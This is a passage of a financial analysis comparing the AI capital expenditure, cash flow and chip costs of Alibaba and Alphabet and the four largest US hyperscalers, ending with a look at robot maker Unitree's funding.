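Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together are likely to spend roughly US$725 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, according to the Reuters story on ARY News. That averages US$181 billion a quarter, about 18 times the US$10.0 billion Alibaba spent in the June quarter and 24 times the US$7.5 billion it spent in the September quarter. At that rate, the four companies would spend the equivalent of Alibaba's original three-year budget of 380 billion yuan (US$56 billion) in four weeks.

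It is fairer to compare Alibaba with a single company such as Alphabet, which also runs a cloud business, designs its own AI chips and develops its own models. In its June investor presentation, Alphabet (2026) forecast capital expenditure of US$180 billion to US$190 billion for the year.

| | Alibaba | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure per year | US$35 billion | US$180–190 billion |
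| As a share of revenue | 22% | about 40% |
| For each dollar of cash from operations | US$3.06 | about US$1.06 |
| Cash and investments minus debt | US$31 billion | US$46 billion |

Alibaba's yearly spending figures are double those for April to September 2026, and its net cash is as of the end of June. Alphabet's spending is its forecast for 2026, its cash flow is for the year to March, and its net cash is as of the end of March. Alphabet's spending is an estimated 42% of revenue if revenue stays at the first quarter's level all year, or about 38% if revenue keeps growing by 22%.

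Alphabet spends about five times as much as Alibaba, and nearly twice as much relative to revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to what Alibaba can afford, because much of it comes from retail businesses that keep little of each sale. From April to September, Alibaba's operations produced about 7 yuan of cash for every 100 yuan of revenue. Alphabet's produced about US$41 for every US$100.

Alphabet can pay for almost all its capital expenditure with the cash it earns, while Alibaba can pay for only a third of its own that way. The two had fairly similar amounts of net cash before their share sales, but Alibaba was using up its cash far faster for its size.

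The gap in spending is also growing. Alphabet expects its capital expenditure to double in 2026 and to rise significantly again in 2027. Alibaba's rose by 75% in the June quarter and 60% in the September quarter, and Wu has since warned that it could fall. These figures may understate the US lead, because hyperscalers also rent data centres that other companies built and financed.

### What a dollar buys

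A Chinese company and a US company that spend the same amount may not get the same amount of computing, mainly because chip prices, chip performance, building costs and electricity costs differ.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A US company pays US$100 for a certain amount of computing, of which US$60 goes to chips and US$40 to the building and other equipment. A Chinese company can put up the same building for 30% less, but its chip costs depend on which chips it can get.

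| What the Chinese company pays for chips | Chips | Building and other equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less for the same computing | US$48 | US$28 | US$76 |
| The same | US$60 | US$28 | US$88 |
| Twice as much for the same computing | US$120 | US$28 | US$148 |

Cheap construction gives the Chinese company an advantage unless its chips cost much more per unit of computing. In the last row they do, so a dollar buys only about two thirds as much computing in China as in the United States. Less efficient chips would widen this gap because the company would also need more buildings and cooling.

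Cheap electricity would not change these totals, because electricity is a running cost, not capital expenditure. But it would make inefficient chips cheaper to use.

There is no sound estimate of which row is most accurate. Companies rarely publish what they pay for chips, and a chip's advertised speed can differ greatly from its speed in real work.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies get less for their money. US export controls keep them from freely buying the most advanced American chips, while Alphabet can choose between its own chips and Nvidia's latest. Wu's November warning was about getting equipment, not money. When a company can't get enough chips, extra money may buy very little computing for a while.

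Alphabet's cloud business is also more profitable, with an operating profit of 33% of revenue in the first quarter, compared with 14% at Alibaba's cloud and chip division in the September quarter. Alphabet may have cheaper computing or charge more, and the two companies calculate profit differently.

Other evidence favours the Chinese companies. Alibaba saves money by using its own chips and says it can build data centres quickly. Yap says Chinese models nearly match American ones on far less funding, but this compares the quality of the models for the money rather than how much computing the money buys. Companies that follow closely behind can save a lot by copying methods that others paid to discover.

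None of this is likely to close the gap in spending. Alphabet would still be buying four times as much computing as Alibaba in the most favourable row, and almost eight times as much in the least favourable.

### Are Chinese companies competing with US firms?

Chu wrote that China's technology companies were raising money to compete with US firms, and Gonzalez (2026) gave the same reason for the placing in *Alibaba raises $10 billion to keep up in the AI race*. Alibaba's own explanation was about customers. Wu told analysts that to capture future growth, "we first need to make these capex investments". Alphabet, which like Alibaba describes its approach as "full stack", gave almost the same reason in June, when it said that demand for its AI services was "meaningfully exceeding" supply.

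Companies have a reason to tell investors about demand rather than about a race, since demand brings in revenue. Alphabet has better evidence of demand than Alibaba does. By the end of March, its cloud customers had signed contracts for US$462 billion of future services, and it expected to turn just over half of that into revenue within two years. Alibaba's case rests mostly on its fast growth and Wu's forecast of a long shortage of computing power.

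It's reasonable to say that Alibaba is competing with US companies, because it offers the same kinds of models and cloud services, but it can't match their spending. Its plans make more sense as an attempt to serve its own customers and stay close behind the best US models than as an attempt to build more than Alphabet or Microsoft.

Unitree competes with other robot makers and does not build large data centres. The roughly 2 billion yuan (US$296 million) it set aside for AI models would cover less than four hours of the four US companies' capital expenditure.

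Among those firms, Unitree is well funded, but it had to sell 10% of the company to raise US$0.9 billion. Figure AI could raise the same amount by selling about 2.3% at its private valuation of US$39 billion. Unitree's market value has since risen above Figure AI's valuation, and was about US$45 billion on 1 December.

Company-by-company comparisons also miss some of the US money going into robots. Alphabet's Intrinsic unit, for example, uses the group's AI models to develop software for industrial robots, and can draw on a parent that earns more cash in two days than Unitree raised in its IPO. Unitree's advantage is in making and selling robots, so if the AI models turn out to matter more than the machines, large US computing budgets could threaten it too.
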